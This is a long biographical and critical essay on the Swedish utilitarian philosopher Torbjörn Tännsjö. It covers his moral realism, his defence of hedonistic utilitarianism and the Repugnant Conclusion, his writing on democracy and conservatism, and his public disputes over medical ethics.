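# Torbjörn Tännsjö: career, books and public role of a Swedish utilitarian philosopher

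## Education, moral realism and early political philosophy, 1966 to 1995

Torbjörn Tännsjö (born in Västerås in 1946) is a Swedish moral philosopher who often takes part in his country's public debates. He took up the Kristian Claëson chair of practical philosophy at Stockholm University in 2002 and has been emeritus since 2014. He defends hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative would produce a greater sum of happiness minus suffering, and has applied it to killing, health care and world government. He also holds that moral questions have true answers regardless of what anyone thinks, a position he developed before he became a professor.

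Swedish universities teach philosophy as two subjects, usually with separate chairs. Theoretical philosophy covers logic, knowledge, language and metaphysics. Practical philosophy covers ethics, value theory, political philosophy and metaethics. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean, whether any are true and how we could know. Despite its name, practical philosophy is not limited to applied questions, and much of Tännsjö's early work was quite abstract.

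### Studies and first posts

In an interview with Richard Marshall for the magazine 3:AM, Tännsjö traced his interest in ethics to two experiences in his youth. The Swedish military conscripted him and threatened him with jail if he refused to serve. At about the same time, his father, who was dying of cancer in uncontrollable pain, begged a doctor for euthanasia and was refused. Tännsjö could not understand why the law obliged him to kill strangers who had not consented, yet forbade a doctor to help a man who had asked to die.

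He began studying practical philosophy at Stockholm in 1966. In 1976 he published *The relevance of metaethics to ethics*, a 226-page book in the university's philosophy series. It is very probably his doctoral thesis, because in the same year he became docent at Stockholm, a rank close to associate professor that normally requires a doctorate. He remained docent until 1993 and then held a research post in political philosophy at the Swedish Council for Research in the Humanities and Social Sciences until 1995. Stockholm University's list of his publications has two strands for these years: papers in metaethics, such as "Moral Conflict and Moral Realism" (1985), and combative papers in political philosophy, including "Against Liberty" (1984), "Against Freedom of Expression" (1985) and "Against Personal Autonomy" (1989).

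### Can we observe that something is bad?

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks. Moral nihilists hold that there are no moral facts, so no act is really right or wrong. Tännsjö told Marshall that analytic philosophers had long taken nihilism for granted. They began to debate realism seriously only after two philosophers independently published arguments for nihilism in 1977.

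J. L. Mackie held in *Ethics* that ordinary moral claims purport to describe objective facts, and that they are all false because no such facts exist. He argued that objective values would be very queer, since merely knowing about them would have to move us to act, and we would need a special faculty to detect them. Gilbert Harman argued that a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber needs the proton to explain what she sees, but that no moral fact is needed to explain why someone who sees children set fire to a cat judges that they are doing wrong. Upbringing and psychology explain that judgement well enough.

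Tännsjö (1990), in *Moral Realism*, set out to show that moral knowledge is possible, and he met Harman on Harman's own ground. He restated the core of the argument the same year in *Visst kan vi observera det goda!* (1990) ("Of course we can observe the good!"), a reply to the philosopher Lars Bergström. It goes roughly like this:

1. We should believe that something exists objectively if and only if our best explanation of some observation has to refer to it. (This is Harman's criterion.)
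2. People observe, by introspection, that their own suffering is intrinsically bad, that is, bad in itself.
3. The best explanation of this observation is that the suffering really is bad.
4. So at least some moral facts exist.

Other realists, including Thomas Nagel, had rejected step 1 as too strict. Tännsjö accepted it, so his argument depends on steps 2 and 3. In his example, his small daughter had woken him at five that morning by jumping on his stomach. He noticed the jumping, the discomfort and the badness of the discomfort. He thought he was about equally sure of all three, and less sure which child had jumped on him.

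Bergström (1990), in *Moraliska observationer* ("Moral observations"), found step 3 unconvincing. He argued that when someone looks at a lit lamp and comes to believe that it is lit, we know a good deal about what causes the belief. Light from the lamp strikes the eye and activates the optic nerve. But we have no idea how the *badness* of an experience could cause anything in a brain. Tännsjö had also argued in the book that the best explanation of why people want an experience for its own sake is that the experience is good. Bergström objected that this assumes human beings are so made that they pursue the good, which is part of what Tännsjö needed to show.

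Tännsjö answered that we know less about ordinary perception than we suppose. He said that jumping three-year-olds do not appear in advanced physics, and that nobody can say how events in the brain produce a judgement. Bergström seems to be right about physics, since turning a switch causes a lamp to light even though no physical theory contains the word "switch". The comparison with introspection supports Tännsjö better, because nobody can say how a pain causes the judgement that one is in pain either, yet we accept that judgement. Bergström granted that it would be unfair to demand a mechanism in one case and not in the other, but he denied that the cases are alike. A pain is a mental state, and he took Tännsjö to hold that its badness is neither mental nor physical.

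Tännsjö replied that he held no such view. He had taken no stand in the book on naturalism, the theory that moral facts are natural facts (so that the badness of a pain might simply be a state of mind), though he was inclined to accept it. In a short rejoinder, Bergström (1990) argued that this left Tännsjö with a dilemma. If naturalism is true, the thesis that we can observe value is trivial, since everyone agrees that we can introspect mental states. If naturalism is false, Tännsjö has no answer to the causal objection.

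The charge of triviality is too quick. Although we already know that we can introspect suffering, it would be significant to learn that we introspect a moral fact when we do so. The other half of the dilemma has mattered more, because Tännsjö later gave up his leaning towards naturalism.

### Pain for no reason

Tännsjö gave Marshall a different argument for realism, one that does not depend on values causing beliefs. Suppose someone inflicts pain on a sentient creature for no reason. The creature does not deserve it, nobody has promised to do it, and it helps neither the creature nor anyone else. Tännsjö holds that this is wrong regardless of what we think about it. If so, at least one moral fact exists, and moral realism is true.

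A nihilist must deny that the act is wrong. She need not call it all right, since on her view no act is right either, but Tännsjö finds even the denial hard to accept. He thinks it also creates difficulties for her with deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, in which an act that is not wrong is ordinarily permissible. He concludes that we should reject nihilism unless we find strong arguments for it, and he has found none, in Mackie and Harman or elsewhere.

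Mackie could reply that he expected people to feel certain that cruelty is objectively wrong, because he thought this error was built into moral language. A follower of Harman would add that sympathy and training explain the certainty, whether or not cruelty is objectively wrong.

Taken as a proof, the argument begs the question. Its premise, that the act is wrong *independently of our conceptualisation*, already contains the conclusion, so nobody who doubted the conclusion would grant the premise. Tännsjö, however, presents the argument less as a proof than as a statement of what we would have to deny if we accepted nihilism. On that reading, we are to compare how sure we are that pointless torment is wrong with how sure we are of, say, Mackie's premise that nothing so queer as a value could exist. Most people will be surer that the torment is wrong, and it is reasonable to give up the less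 certain belief.

This works fairly well against Mackie, who agreed that when we call an act wrong, we mean that it is objectively wrong. It works less well against an expressivist, who thinks that moral judgements express attitudes rather than describe facts. She can condemn the torment as fiercely as anyone and still reject the words "independently of our conceptualisation". Most of us feel certain in condemning the torment, but it is much less clear whether that certainty extends to those words, which Tännsjö needs for his argument.

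### From naturalism to norms

Tännsjö set out the mature version of his realism in *From Reasons to Norms* (2010), which grew out of discussions with Derek Parfit, Wlodek Rabinowicz and John Broome. In the book he defends non-naturalism, the view that moral facts exist but are not the kind that the sciences study. He told Marshall that he is now a "decided" non-naturalist, and named Parfit and David Enoch as philosophers moving in the same direction.

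The change creates difficulties for Tännsjö. A non-naturalist who still claimed that badness causes our beliefs about badness would face Bergström's causal objection in full. One who dropped the claim would need another answer to Harman, and the obvious one is Nagel's, that the criterion was too strict. Mackie's complaint about queerness is also stronger against moral facts that are unlike anything in the natural world. The advantage is that Tännsjö no longer has to say which natural property badness or wrongness is.

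He changed his mind about obligation as well. In 1990, when he said that a particular act ought to be done, he meant that it had better consequences than every alternative, much as G. E. Moore had in 1903. He thought that once we know which option realises the most intrinsic value, no important moral problem remains, only the practical problem of carrying it out. By 2010 he held that "What ought to be done?" is the one basic question of ethics and that it has an objectively correct answer. He also denied that prudence, aesthetics and rationality supply rival kinds of "ought".

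Tännsjö holds that a moral reason is just whatever explains why we ought to do something, whereas many of his colleagues start from reasons and use them to explain obligations. For him, the explanation is a deduction, such as "We ought to keep our promises; I have promised to do F; so I ought to do F." The model comes from an older philosophy of science, in which explaining an event means deriving it from a general law. It fits moral theories built on exceptionless principles, including utilitarianism. Anyone who doubts that morality has such principles will doubt the model too, and many philosophers of science no longer accept it even for scientific explanation.

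### Testing moral theories

If moral questions have true answers, normative ethics is a search for them, and Tännsjö's method resembles hypothesis testing. He takes the most promising moral theories, constructs thought experiments in which their implications conflict, and compares those implications with his own intuitions about each case. The theory that best explains the content of those intuitions gains support through inference to the best explanation. He chose killing as a main test case because utilitarians disagree about it with those who forbid the intentional killing of innocents and with those who base morality on self-ownership.

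For Tännsjö, an intuition counts as evidence only after it has gone through what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, which means learning as much as one can about where the reaction comes from. If the intuition fades, we discard it. Sometimes we should discard it even if it stays, for instance when it is a mental shortcut that serves us well in most situations but may mislead us in this one.

His example is the well-known puzzle in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a big man onto the tracks. Most people feel that pushing him would be wrong, but Tännsjö sets this feeling aside as a product of quick thinking. He also suspects that people who report an intuition in favour of pushing are just applying utilitarianism, which recommends the push, or something like it, so their verdict gives the theory no independent support. He concludes that we lack evidence either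 way in this case.

That result is scrupulous and goes against his own interest, but the filter is hard to apply evenly. Evolution and upbringing probably lie behind nearly every moral reaction we have, including the horror at pointless pain on which Tännsjö rests his realism. He believes that we have access to the truth about pointless pain, and he may be right, but he needs to explain why one deep-seated reaction passes the filter and another does not. The quickness of the second reaction is not enough to explain the difference, since the first is quick as well.

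Marshall, crediting the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, put to Tännsjö an objection from moral disagreement. Because people have systematically failed to find deep moral agreement, the objection goes, we have no way of knowing moral facts even if they exist, and might do better to stop believing in them. Tännsjö's own surveys produced unwelcome evidence of disagreement. Chinese respondents were generally much more reluctant than Westerners to kill to save lives. This suggested to him that culture shapes reactions even to trolley cases, and that such cases are less useful than philosophers had hoped.

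He answered that surveys cannot count for or against a moral theory. When cultures disagree, some of their views must be false, and discovering this can help us see beyond our own perspective. Cultures that agree may all be mistaken, though it is at least possible that they agree because they have found the truth. He also repeated Parfit's remark that people have only recently begun to pursue ethics freely and systematically, without deference to religion or other authorities, and concluded that we should wait and see.

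The reply answers the crude version of the objection, because disagreement alone does not show that there are no moral truths. It is a weaker defence of the claim that we have moral knowledge. If convergence would be a sign that people are tracking moral truth, then the lack of it is at least slight evidence that they are not. That evidence is weaker if ethics is a young subject, but philosophers have been arguing about it since antiquity.

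### Conservatism, democracy and the Left Party

Tännsjö has belonged to Sweden's Left Party since 1970, when it still called itself communist. After the party dropped that label in 1990, he helped write its first new programme. He titled the first volume of his memoirs *Vänsterdocenten* ("the left-wing docent", 2017).

Although he was on the left, Tännsjö published a sympathetic study of conservatism, *Conservatism for Our Time*, in the same year (Tännsjö, 1990). He defined conservatism as the view that whatever exists as a well-established fact ought to continue to exist because it is well established. This definition does not tie conservatism to the political right. Greens who want to preserve an environment reason conservatively, and so might a socialist in a country that already has socialism.

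Tännsjö drew that last conclusion himself. Jens Johansson noted in a review of the later Swedish version of the book (*Recensioner*, 2002) that in the English original Tännsjö applied conservatism to nuclear deterrence, the survival of the human species and "real socialism", the system of the Soviet bloc. The original came out in June 1990, months after most of that bloc had collapsed. In the Swedish version Tännsjö conceded that the institutions of real socialism had never been well established in the way a conservative requires. This saves the definition, but if only an institution's fall shows that it was not well established, the doctrine gives little guidance on which existing institutions to preserve.

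*Populist Democracy* (1993) is closer to Tännsjö's own politics. By "populist" he means that the people rule themselves by majority decision, directly or through a representative parliament, not that demagogues lead them. Arrhenius, in *Defining Democratic Decision Making*, sets out the definition roughly as follows. A group chooses democratically between A and B when the outcome is A if the majority prefers A, and would have been B if the majority had preferred B. A dictator who happens to want what most people want meets the first condition but fails the second, because he would have imposed A whatever they preferred.

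Tännsjö equates a voter's preference with the vote she casts. Arrhenius calls this definition simple, quite clear and a useful starting point. It makes whether a decision was democratic a factual question that can be answered without examining voters' private attitudes. The drawback is that a voter who is frightened, deceived or voting tactically counts as preferring whatever she votes for.

Tännsjö contrasts populist democracy with elitist democracy, in which the people choose their rulers but do not rule. He told Marshall that many European countries come close to the populist kind. Voters elect a parliament by proportional representation, its parties represent the range of opinion among citizens, and one can reasonably claim that the people rule through it. Under the American two-party system, he thinks, one can reasonably claim only that the people choose their rulers. The contrast is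 probably too sharp. People vote for whole party programmes, so even a perfectly proportional parliament can go against the popular majority on a single question.

More than thirty years later, Bergström was still asking how this fits with utilitarianism. Majorities will sometimes choose policies that produce less happiness than the alternatives. Bergström (2025) asked whether a politician should then do what she believes is morally right or what she believes is democratically right. In *Svar till Bergström* (2025) ("Reply to Bergström"), Tännsjö defended democracy by its results, arguing among other things that despotic governments run a greater risk of degenerating. This gives a utilitarian a reason to want democratic institutions, but it makes majority rule a means, so a politician who accepts it will have to put the best outcome first whenever she is sure that it conflicts with the majority's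 choice.

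## The Gothenburg chair and the defence of utilitarianism, 1995 to 2004

In 1995 Tännsjö left Stockholm for the chair of practical philosophy at the University of Gothenburg. Stockholm University gives 2001 as his last year in Gothenburg, while Rabinowicz (2009), in *Research in Practical Philosophy in Sweden*, gives 2002. Rabinowicz writes that Tännsjö's arrival began "a demanding process of giving the subject solidity, direction and international connection". This assessment may be friendly, since Rabinowicz drew on a report by Christian Munthe, a lecturer who joined the department under Tännsjö. But the department's research did change direction, and Tännsjö's own fields, normative ethics and bioethics, dominated it for some years. In 1998 the department held an international conference on sport and values, which led to a book that Tännsjö edited with his colleague Claudio Tamburrini.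 He also published two books of his own in English and four in Swedish.

*Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (Tännsjö, 1998), the more theoretical of the English books, defends the moral theory he is best known for and reworks articles from some twenty years. Tännsjö tried to show that the theory gives at least a good explanation of the moral judgements we would keep after careful reflection. He did not try to prove it, because he thinks philosophy has no conclusive arguments. He held that all that matters in the end is how experiences feel. The theory was out of fashion, and most of the remaining utilitarians thought that what matters is whether people get what they want.

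### One level of happiness at a time

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit had objected that pleasures have no distinctive quality in common. Quenching a thirst, listening to music, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy all feel different. If they share no such quality, it is unclear what a hedonist could be adding up.

Tännsjö replied in the book that every experience has a "hedonic tone", and that we become aware of it when it changes for better or worse. He later put the point in terms of mood. He told Marshall that when someone is enjoying a good meal and an interesting conversation while thinking about how well her children are doing, we need not score the three pleasures on one scale and add them. In his view, they and many other factors put her in a certain mood, and her level of mood at that moment is how happy she is.

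The later version is the better answer. It makes the meal and the conversation causes of happiness rather than parts of it, so how much they differ doesn't matter. But it requires mood to have a single level, and a person who feels both grief and relief at a funeral may not be able to identify one. Tännsjö can answer that she is at some level whether or not she can tell, since he holds that people often misjudge how they feel. That answer protects the theory, but it makes the claim that mood has a single level hard to test.

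Another critic, James Griffin, pointed to Freud, who was dying in pain and refused any drug stronger than aspirin because he preferred thinking in torment to not thinking clearly. Tännsjö accepted that people rank their options on grounds other than how they feel, but he thought this showed only that not everyone is a hedonist.

### A unit of happiness

A utilitarian needs a unit to compare one person's gain with another's loss. Tännsjö started from a proposal by the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth, whose unit was the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice, lasting for the shortest time she can notice. Edgeworth counted all such increases as equal, whoever has them. Suppose a change raises one person's mood by three just noticeable steps for ten moments, and lowers another's by five steps for four moments. The first person gains 30 units, or "hedons", and the second loses 20,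 so the change is an improvement of 10. The moments are measured in felt time rather than clock time, so an hour that seems long counts for more than one that seems short.

Tännsjö found a flaw in this. A person may notice no difference between states A and B, or between B and C, but still notice that C is worse than A. If only noticeable differences count, A and B are equally good, and so are B and C, yet A is better than C. These claims contradict each other unless we deny that two things equal in value to a third are equal to each other.

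He concluded that some differences in happiness are real although the person cannot notice them directly. We can detect them by comparison with a third state. Suppose a person notices no difference between states A and B. If they notice that C is worse than A but not that C is worse than B, then B must be slightly worse than A. He argued that the unit of happiness should therefore be the smallest such difference, one that we cannot divide further. He returned to the idea in his 2000 essay "The Least Subnoticeable Difference".

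He also chose this unit over Edgeworth's because he thought it fairer. Two people's happiness might rise by the same two steps, with one person noticing each step and the other noticing only that she feels better at the end. Edgeworth's method would credit the first with a larger gain, though the second is merely a worse judge of her own feelings.

The method still favours people whose happiness has more steps. Tännsjö accepted this because he thought they have more happiness to gain or lose. But no one's experience shows that one person's smallest step is worth exactly as much as another's. Tännsjö admitted that this equality is a normative stipulation, and that classical utilitarians were wrong to think their standard purely empirical. He has shown how to compare people's happiness once we grant the stipulation, but a critic who would rather treat everyone's best possible state as equally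 good can reject it.

The small unit also has an alarming consequence, which Tännsjö, at Parfit's suggestion, called the ultra repugnant conclusion. If torturing someone makes her a million units worse off, it would be right to torture her so that a million and one very happy people each gain one unit, a benefit none of them would notice at the time. Tännsjö accepted this conclusion too. He argued that we recoil from it because we cannot imagine very large numbers, and that each of the many improvements is real, however small.

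### The experience machine

Robert Nozick asked his readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experiences they liked. They would think they were writing a great novel or making friends, while in fact they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Nozick believed that we would not plug in, and took this to show that something matters to us besides experience, such as living in contact with reality.

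Tännsjö doubted that everyone would refuse to enter the machine. Some people might stay out only because they feared what the operators would do to them, or because the choice seemed irrevocable. If the machine let its users out once a year to reconsider, he was not sure they would leave for good. His main reply was that Nozick begs the question by inferring what is good for us from what we want. Hedonists deny that the two always go together. Nozick later said that contact with reality is important whether or not we desire it. Tännsjö answered that Nozick was then stating his view without arguing for it.

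This answers the argument from desire, but not the example itself. Many people judge that the life in the tank is worse, and that judgement is about value, not about what they want. Tännsjö himself accepts such judgements as evidence if they survive an inquiry into their origins, so he needs to explain this one away.

Tännsjö began with another case, in which a retired carpenter is so afraid of accidents that he will not travel to see his children. He refuses a harmless drug that would relax him, so his friend, a doctor, bakes it into his birthday cake. He visits his children, is slightly happier, and thanks her. Tännsjö held without hesitation that she did the right thing, and concluded that having one's own will respected has no value in itself. But the carpenter ends up with more real contact with his children, so a reader can agree that the doctor acted rightly and still think that the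 tank leaves out something valuable.

### Right acts and good people

Utilitarianism seems to require parents to treat their children like strangers. To soften this demand, Tännsjö used Parfit's idea of blameless wrongdoing, a wrong act that comes from a character it is right to have. In Parfit's example, Clare helps her own child when she could have done more good by helping a stranger. Her act is therefore wrong, but she deserves no blame because she acted out of love for her child, and the world is better for her having that love.

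Jonathan Dancy objected that Clare's act must then be right. If she could have helped the stranger only by being a less loving person, he argued, helping would have made things worse overall. Tännsjö replied that she would have remained just as loving but acted out of character once, through a kind of weakness of will, with better results. He called such an act "blameful rightdoing". The reply works only if people can act out of character. If Clare could not have helped the stranger, she had no better alternative, and on Tännsjö's principle her act was right.

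Tännsjö applies both ideas to the big man whose death would stop the trolley and save five people. He told Marshall that it is right to push the man, but that we should try not to become people who could do it, because such people are dangerous. In his view, someone who pushes deserves blame for being capable of it, even though the act is right. Someone who cannot bring herself to push acts wrongly, but her reluctance is a sign that she has become a good person.

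Tännsjö holds that our intuition about the case is no evidence either way. If good people would feel reluctant to push whether or not pushing is right, we have a further reason, besides the quickness of the feeling, not to treat it as a guide. But a utilitarian could say the same about almost any counterexample. If she did, she would have no intuitions left to test her theory against, and Tännsjö's method depends on such tests.

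### From a happy world to a crowded one

Parfit gave the name Repugnant Conclusion to the claim that, for any population of at least ten billion very happy people, some much larger population would be better even though its members have lives barely worth living. The claim follows from the total view, which ranks populations by the sum of their members' welfare. Ten billion people at welfare 100 have a total of 1 trillion, so on this view any population of more than a trillion people at welfare 1 would be better.

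Parfit thought this was a strong reason to reject the total view. Tännsjö spent a couple of weeks with him in Oxford discussing hedonistic utilitarianism while writing the 1998 book, but still called the conclusion "unsought, but acceptable". He went further in a 2002 article in *Utilitas*, "Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion".

*Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (Tännsjö, 2020) restates what Tännsjö considers the most compelling argument from the earlier article. The argument does not assume utilitarianism. We start with world A, the ten billion people at 100, and make two kinds of change.

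1. We raise them all to 101 and add ten billion people at 50. Nobody is worse off, and the new people are glad to exist.
2. We level everyone to 76. The better-off lose 25 each, while the worse-off gain 26, so the new world has both more happiness and more equality.

Each change looks like an improvement. If we repeat the pair seventeen times in the same proportions, we reach world Z, which has about 1.3 quadrillion people at just under 1. If every world in the series is better than the one before, Z is better than A.

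An egalitarian might object that adding worse-off people creates inequality. Tännsjö answers that the added people have no complaint, since they would otherwise not have existed. He also thinks that the theories designed to avoid the conclusion have worse problems. If we maximise average happiness, for instance, couples in a world where everyone's life is terrible ought to have children whose lives are slightly less terrible but still not worth living. If we count new lives as an improvement only above some critical level, we get a similar conclusion about huge populations at that level, and the choice of level is arbitrary.

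### How good is an ordinary life?

Tännsjö also argues that the conclusion is less repugnant than it looks. He says we should not ask which world we would like to live in, because the answer is obvious and irrelevant. If we do ask, he thinks we should remember that we would very probably not exist in the world with fewer people. He adds that our sympathy does not grow in proportion to the number of people, so we should extend it to large numbers "mechanically, if necessary".

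Tännsjö's most controversial claim is that lives barely worth living are much like those of comfortable people in rich countries. He thinks most people can live lives worth experiencing once their basic needs are met, but that they rarely rise above that level for long, and that bliss is brief and has little to do with wealth. World Z would then contain a very large number of people living roughly as his readers do.

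Petersen, in *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*, doubts this. A comfortable person who lost an arm, and with it the sports he loved, could be much worse off and still have a life worth living. If so, his life before the accident was well above the minimum. Tännsjö had answered such cases in 2002 by reporting that members of a disability organisation told him their lives were, after a time, different but no worse. Petersen accepts that many people adapt, but he had taught mentally ill people who said that their lives had become significantly worse and were still worth living.

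Petersen's evidence is anecdotal, as is Tännsjö's, but Petersen needs only some such people to make his point. Tännsjö's claim is also very strong if we take the numbers literally. He suggests that an ordinary life may total +1 hedon, which on Edgeworth's scale means that happiness exceeds unhappiness by one just noticeable step for one moment. It would be a remarkable coincidence if ordinary lives came out so close to zero. They are more plausibly just much closer to zero than to the lives in world A.

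Gustaf Arrhenius, later Tännsjö's colleague at Stockholm, argued that the comparison with our own lives misses the point. Suppose our lives are barely worth living, and the future could contain either far more people at our level or the same number of people as now, all very happy. Arrhenius thinks the second future is obviously better. As Petersen reconstructs Tännsjö's position, we cannot imagine lives so much better than our own, and should therefore rely on the argument for Z instead. This reply is weak, because philosophers regularly reason about lives they cannot picture, and the argument for Z itself begins with such lives. Petersen nevertheless denies that Arrhenius's verdict is obvious. He compares the choice to one between giving one's elderly father a drug that would add fifty blissful years to his life and having a child with an ordinary life.

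### Parfit, Arrhenius and the 2021 statement

Parfit never accepted the conclusion. Parfit (2016) replied that even if we cannot imagine large numbers, we can understand the belief that *no* number of lives barely worth living would be better than many very good ones. He defended this belief by ranking some goods above any quantity of others. In his world Z, the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, have gone, and only "muzak and potatoes" remain.

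Tännsjö replies that Parfit's worry is then about losing Mozart, not about large numbers. He imagines a world A of ten billion blue whales, always calm and well fed, with 1,000 hedons each. World Z contains ordinary human beings, who sleep for a third of their lives, are anxious or grieving for another third, and end up at +1. All the higher pleasures are in Z, and few people would find it repugnant to prefer Z.

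The whale example shows that our reaction depends on how we fill in the two worlds, but not that the Repugnant Conclusion is true. The conclusion covers *every* possible population of very happy people, so, as Tännsjö grants, it would be refuted by a single such population that no crowded world could be better than. Parfit's musical example might be such a case. But as Parfit saw, music runs fairly smoothly from Mozart through Haydn to the mediocre, and it is hard to find a point on that scale where no amount of slightly worse music could make up for the loss of the better music.

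Arrhenius approached the problem through formal proofs. He showed that certain conditions, each of which seems hard to deny, cannot all hold together. Rocché, in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, sets out a simple version, which draws on Arrhenius and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng:

- Adding people with lives worth living does not make a population worse.
- Of two populations of the same size, one with both higher average welfare and more equality is better.
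- If one population is better than a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is better than the third.
- The Repugnant Conclusion is false.

Tännsjö gives up the last condition and keeps the others. This is consistent, and the proof gives him some support, because anyone who rejects the conclusion must give up something else that looks plausible. But Arrhenius also described a Very Repugnant Conclusion, on which a population with any number of terrible lives can be better than a very happy one if it also contains enough lives barely worth living. The total view implies this too. Tännsjö answers that a terrible total may come from a very long life that is only slightly bad at each moment. If intense suffering troubles us, we can give it extra weight and keep a total view, but this would no longer be the hedonistic utilitarianism of 1998, which counts every unit equally.

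The two men have disagreed about the problem but have also worked on it together. In 2004 Tännsjö reprinted his article in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, a collection he edited with the Danish philosopher Jesper Ryberg and the first book entirely about the subject. Ryberg, Arrhenius and Tännsjö also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Repugnant Conclusion*, which says that apparently sound reasoning leads to "an absurd conclusion", although Tännsjö thinks the conclusion is true.

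In 2021 Tännsjö and 28 other philosophers, economists and researchers published a joint statement in *Utilitas*, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021). They agreed that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They saw no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent just because the conclusion follows from many plausible principles, and they held that a theory's other properties matter and may prove decisive. Arrhenius did not sign the statement.

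The statement supports Tännsjö on a narrow point, that a theory does not fail merely because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. The signatories neither endorsed nor rejected the conclusion, and they agreed for different reasons. Some distrust intuitions about huge numbers, some read the impossibility proofs as arguments for the conclusion, and others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning for the question to arise. Zuber and colleagues also noted that Parfit, late in his career, called part of his earlier reasoning a "mistake", because the implausibility of a conclusion does not by itself defeat a strong argument for it. They conceded that he might never have agreed with their three points.

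## Medical ethics, killing and public controversy, 1990s to 2020

Tännsjö took up medical ethics when most Swedish philosophers still avoided it. The doctor and novelist P. C. Jersild wrote in *Etikprofessorn* (2018), his review of Tännsjö's memoir of the same name, that doctors had long kept the subject to themselves, theologians regarded ethics as their territory, and many philosophers looked down on "blood and sperm philosophy". Tännsjö agreed to run Stockholm University's course in medical ethics in 1989, and about two years later he caused his first national row.

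### Abortion and the message of a law

Around 1991 Tännsjö published an article on prenatal diagnosis in *Dagens Nyheter*, Sweden's leading newspaper. He argued that a pregnant woman should be free to have any test she wanted and then decide for herself about abortion. He later summarised the argument for Marshall. If the state lets a woman have an abortion because the fetus has Down syndrome, but not because it has the "wrong" sex, it tells people that children of either sex are welcome and disabled children are not. In his view, the state avoids ranking children this way if it leaves the reasons to the woman.

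Alf Svensson, the leader of the Christian Democrats, publicly demanded that Tännsjö immediately lose his post as docent. Tännsjö kept the post, and Jersild notes that Tännsjö now counts Svensson among his friends.

The argument gives the state a good reason not to rank grounds for abortion, but it doesn't show that women should be free to have an abortion on any ground. A ban on all selective abortion would also treat every trait alike. To rule out such a ban, Tännsjö needs a separate argument for the woman's freedom.

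Swedish law already gave her much of that freedom. As Tännsjö noted in *Ett stickspår i dödshjälpsdebatten* (1992) ("A sidetrack in the euthanasia debate"), a woman could have an abortion before the end of the eighteenth week without giving a reason. Restricting her grounds for abortion would therefore have mattered mostly for later abortions and for the tests she could get. The tests are the harder problem, because a hospital that offers every pregnant woman a test for Down syndrome but offers nobody a test for sex expresses much the same ranking without any law. Tännsjö's proposal avoids this only if women can get any test they ask for.

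### The Stockholm chair and the Karolinska dispute

While he was a professor in Gothenburg, Tännsjö kept living in Stockholm and commuted by train twice a week. He wanted a post nearer home, and in 2002 he took the Kristian Claëson chair. He also directed the Stockholm Centre for Health Care Ethics, which Stockholm University ran with the Royal Institute of Technology and Karolinska Institutet, the city's medical university. By 2011, according to the University of Münster, he sat on Karolinska's ethics board and on the medical ethics committee of the National Board of Health and Welfare, the agency that oversees Swedish health care. According to Stockholm University, he was also a scientific adviser to the prison service.

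He had first tried to get a post at Karolinska itself. Jersild, who sat on its governing board from 2001 to 2007, was pressing Karolinska to create a chair in medical ethics. The leadership agreed to start with a part-time professorship and wanted to give it to Erwin Bischofberger, a Jesuit who had worked with Karolinska before. Jersild accepted this as a stopgap. The permanent chair eventually went to a doctor, Niels Lynöe.

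Tännsjö regarded his exclusion as a *yrkesförbud*, a ban on practising one's profession, and used the word in a chapter title in his memoirs. By June 2005 the dispute had reached the editorial page of the newspaper *Aftonbladet*, where Helle Klein asked whether Karolinska wanted such a ban. Tännsjö was angry enough to ask the head of Karolinska to return the books he had sent with personal dedications. He also blamed Jersild for not fighting for him.

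Jersild agrees that Karolinska bungled the matter and that Tännsjö suffered for it, but he thinks the leadership simply did not want Tännsjö. It objected that he had no experience of health care, and it feared that he would use Karolinska as a base for spectacular public statements. Jersild calls this "not very pretty". He himself mainly wanted a professor the leadership would accept, whoever that was.

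"Professional ban" is too strong a term, since Tännsjö held a chair in the same city. It is also reasonable to want clinical experience in someone who teaches future doctors, though the requirement would exclude most philosophers. If Jersild is right, Karolinska also held it against Tännsjö that he might argue publicly for unpopular conclusions. That is harder to defend, because doing so is a large part of the job of a professor of medical ethics. Karolinska made him an affiliated professor in 2007, and he now says he is lucky that things turned out as they did.

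Tännsjö has never liked the title "ethics professor". In the preface to his memoir, *Etikprofessorn* (2018), he writes that he corrects anyone who introduces him as an ethicist and asks them to say "practical philosopher". He explains that theologians had laid claim to the word "ethicist", and that Swedish society gives its ethicists many questionable roles, some of which he has played badly himself. He told Marshall that a philosopher has a fairly modest job on an ethics board, which is to work out what the main moral theories imply for a practical question and find out where they agree.

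### Coercion and the end of life

*Coercive Care* (1999) applied this method to forced treatment. Tännsjö found that different basic theories often support the same policy, which he calls overlapping consensus. For example, someone who believes that we own ourselves will object to treating a competent adult against her will. A utilitarian may also object, but because people usually know their own interests and may avoid doctors who might force treatment on them.

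In 2000 a critic in the medical journal Läkartidningen read Tännsjö as saying that compulsory care should depend on whether an effective treatment exists. The critic objected that doctors cannot know whether a treatment works for a particular patient until they have tried it, so on a strict reading no court in "Tännsjö's realm" could sentence anyone to care. The critic also disliked living wills for psychosis, in which patients decide while well how doctors should treat them if they relapse. The critic wrote that if the illness prevents a patient from reconsidering, doctors should presume that she wants the care they can offer.

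The point about uncertainty is fair, though a court could ask whether a treatment is *likely* to work. The presumption about relapse is less convincing. A patient who refuses a drug in advance is thinking of exactly the time when she will be unable to reconsider, and the critic's rule would set her refusal aside then. Still, the dispute shows that a consensus on respecting patients' choices may settle little, because it leaves open which choices doctors should respect.

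Tännsjö told Marshall that he was "utterly pessimistic" about consensus on euthanasia and abortion, and in 2007 he published the article "Why No Compromise Is Possible". His 1992 essay had already described how far apart the positions on euthanasia were. At the liberal extreme, the law would treat a request for euthanasia as Swedish law treats a request for an early abortion.

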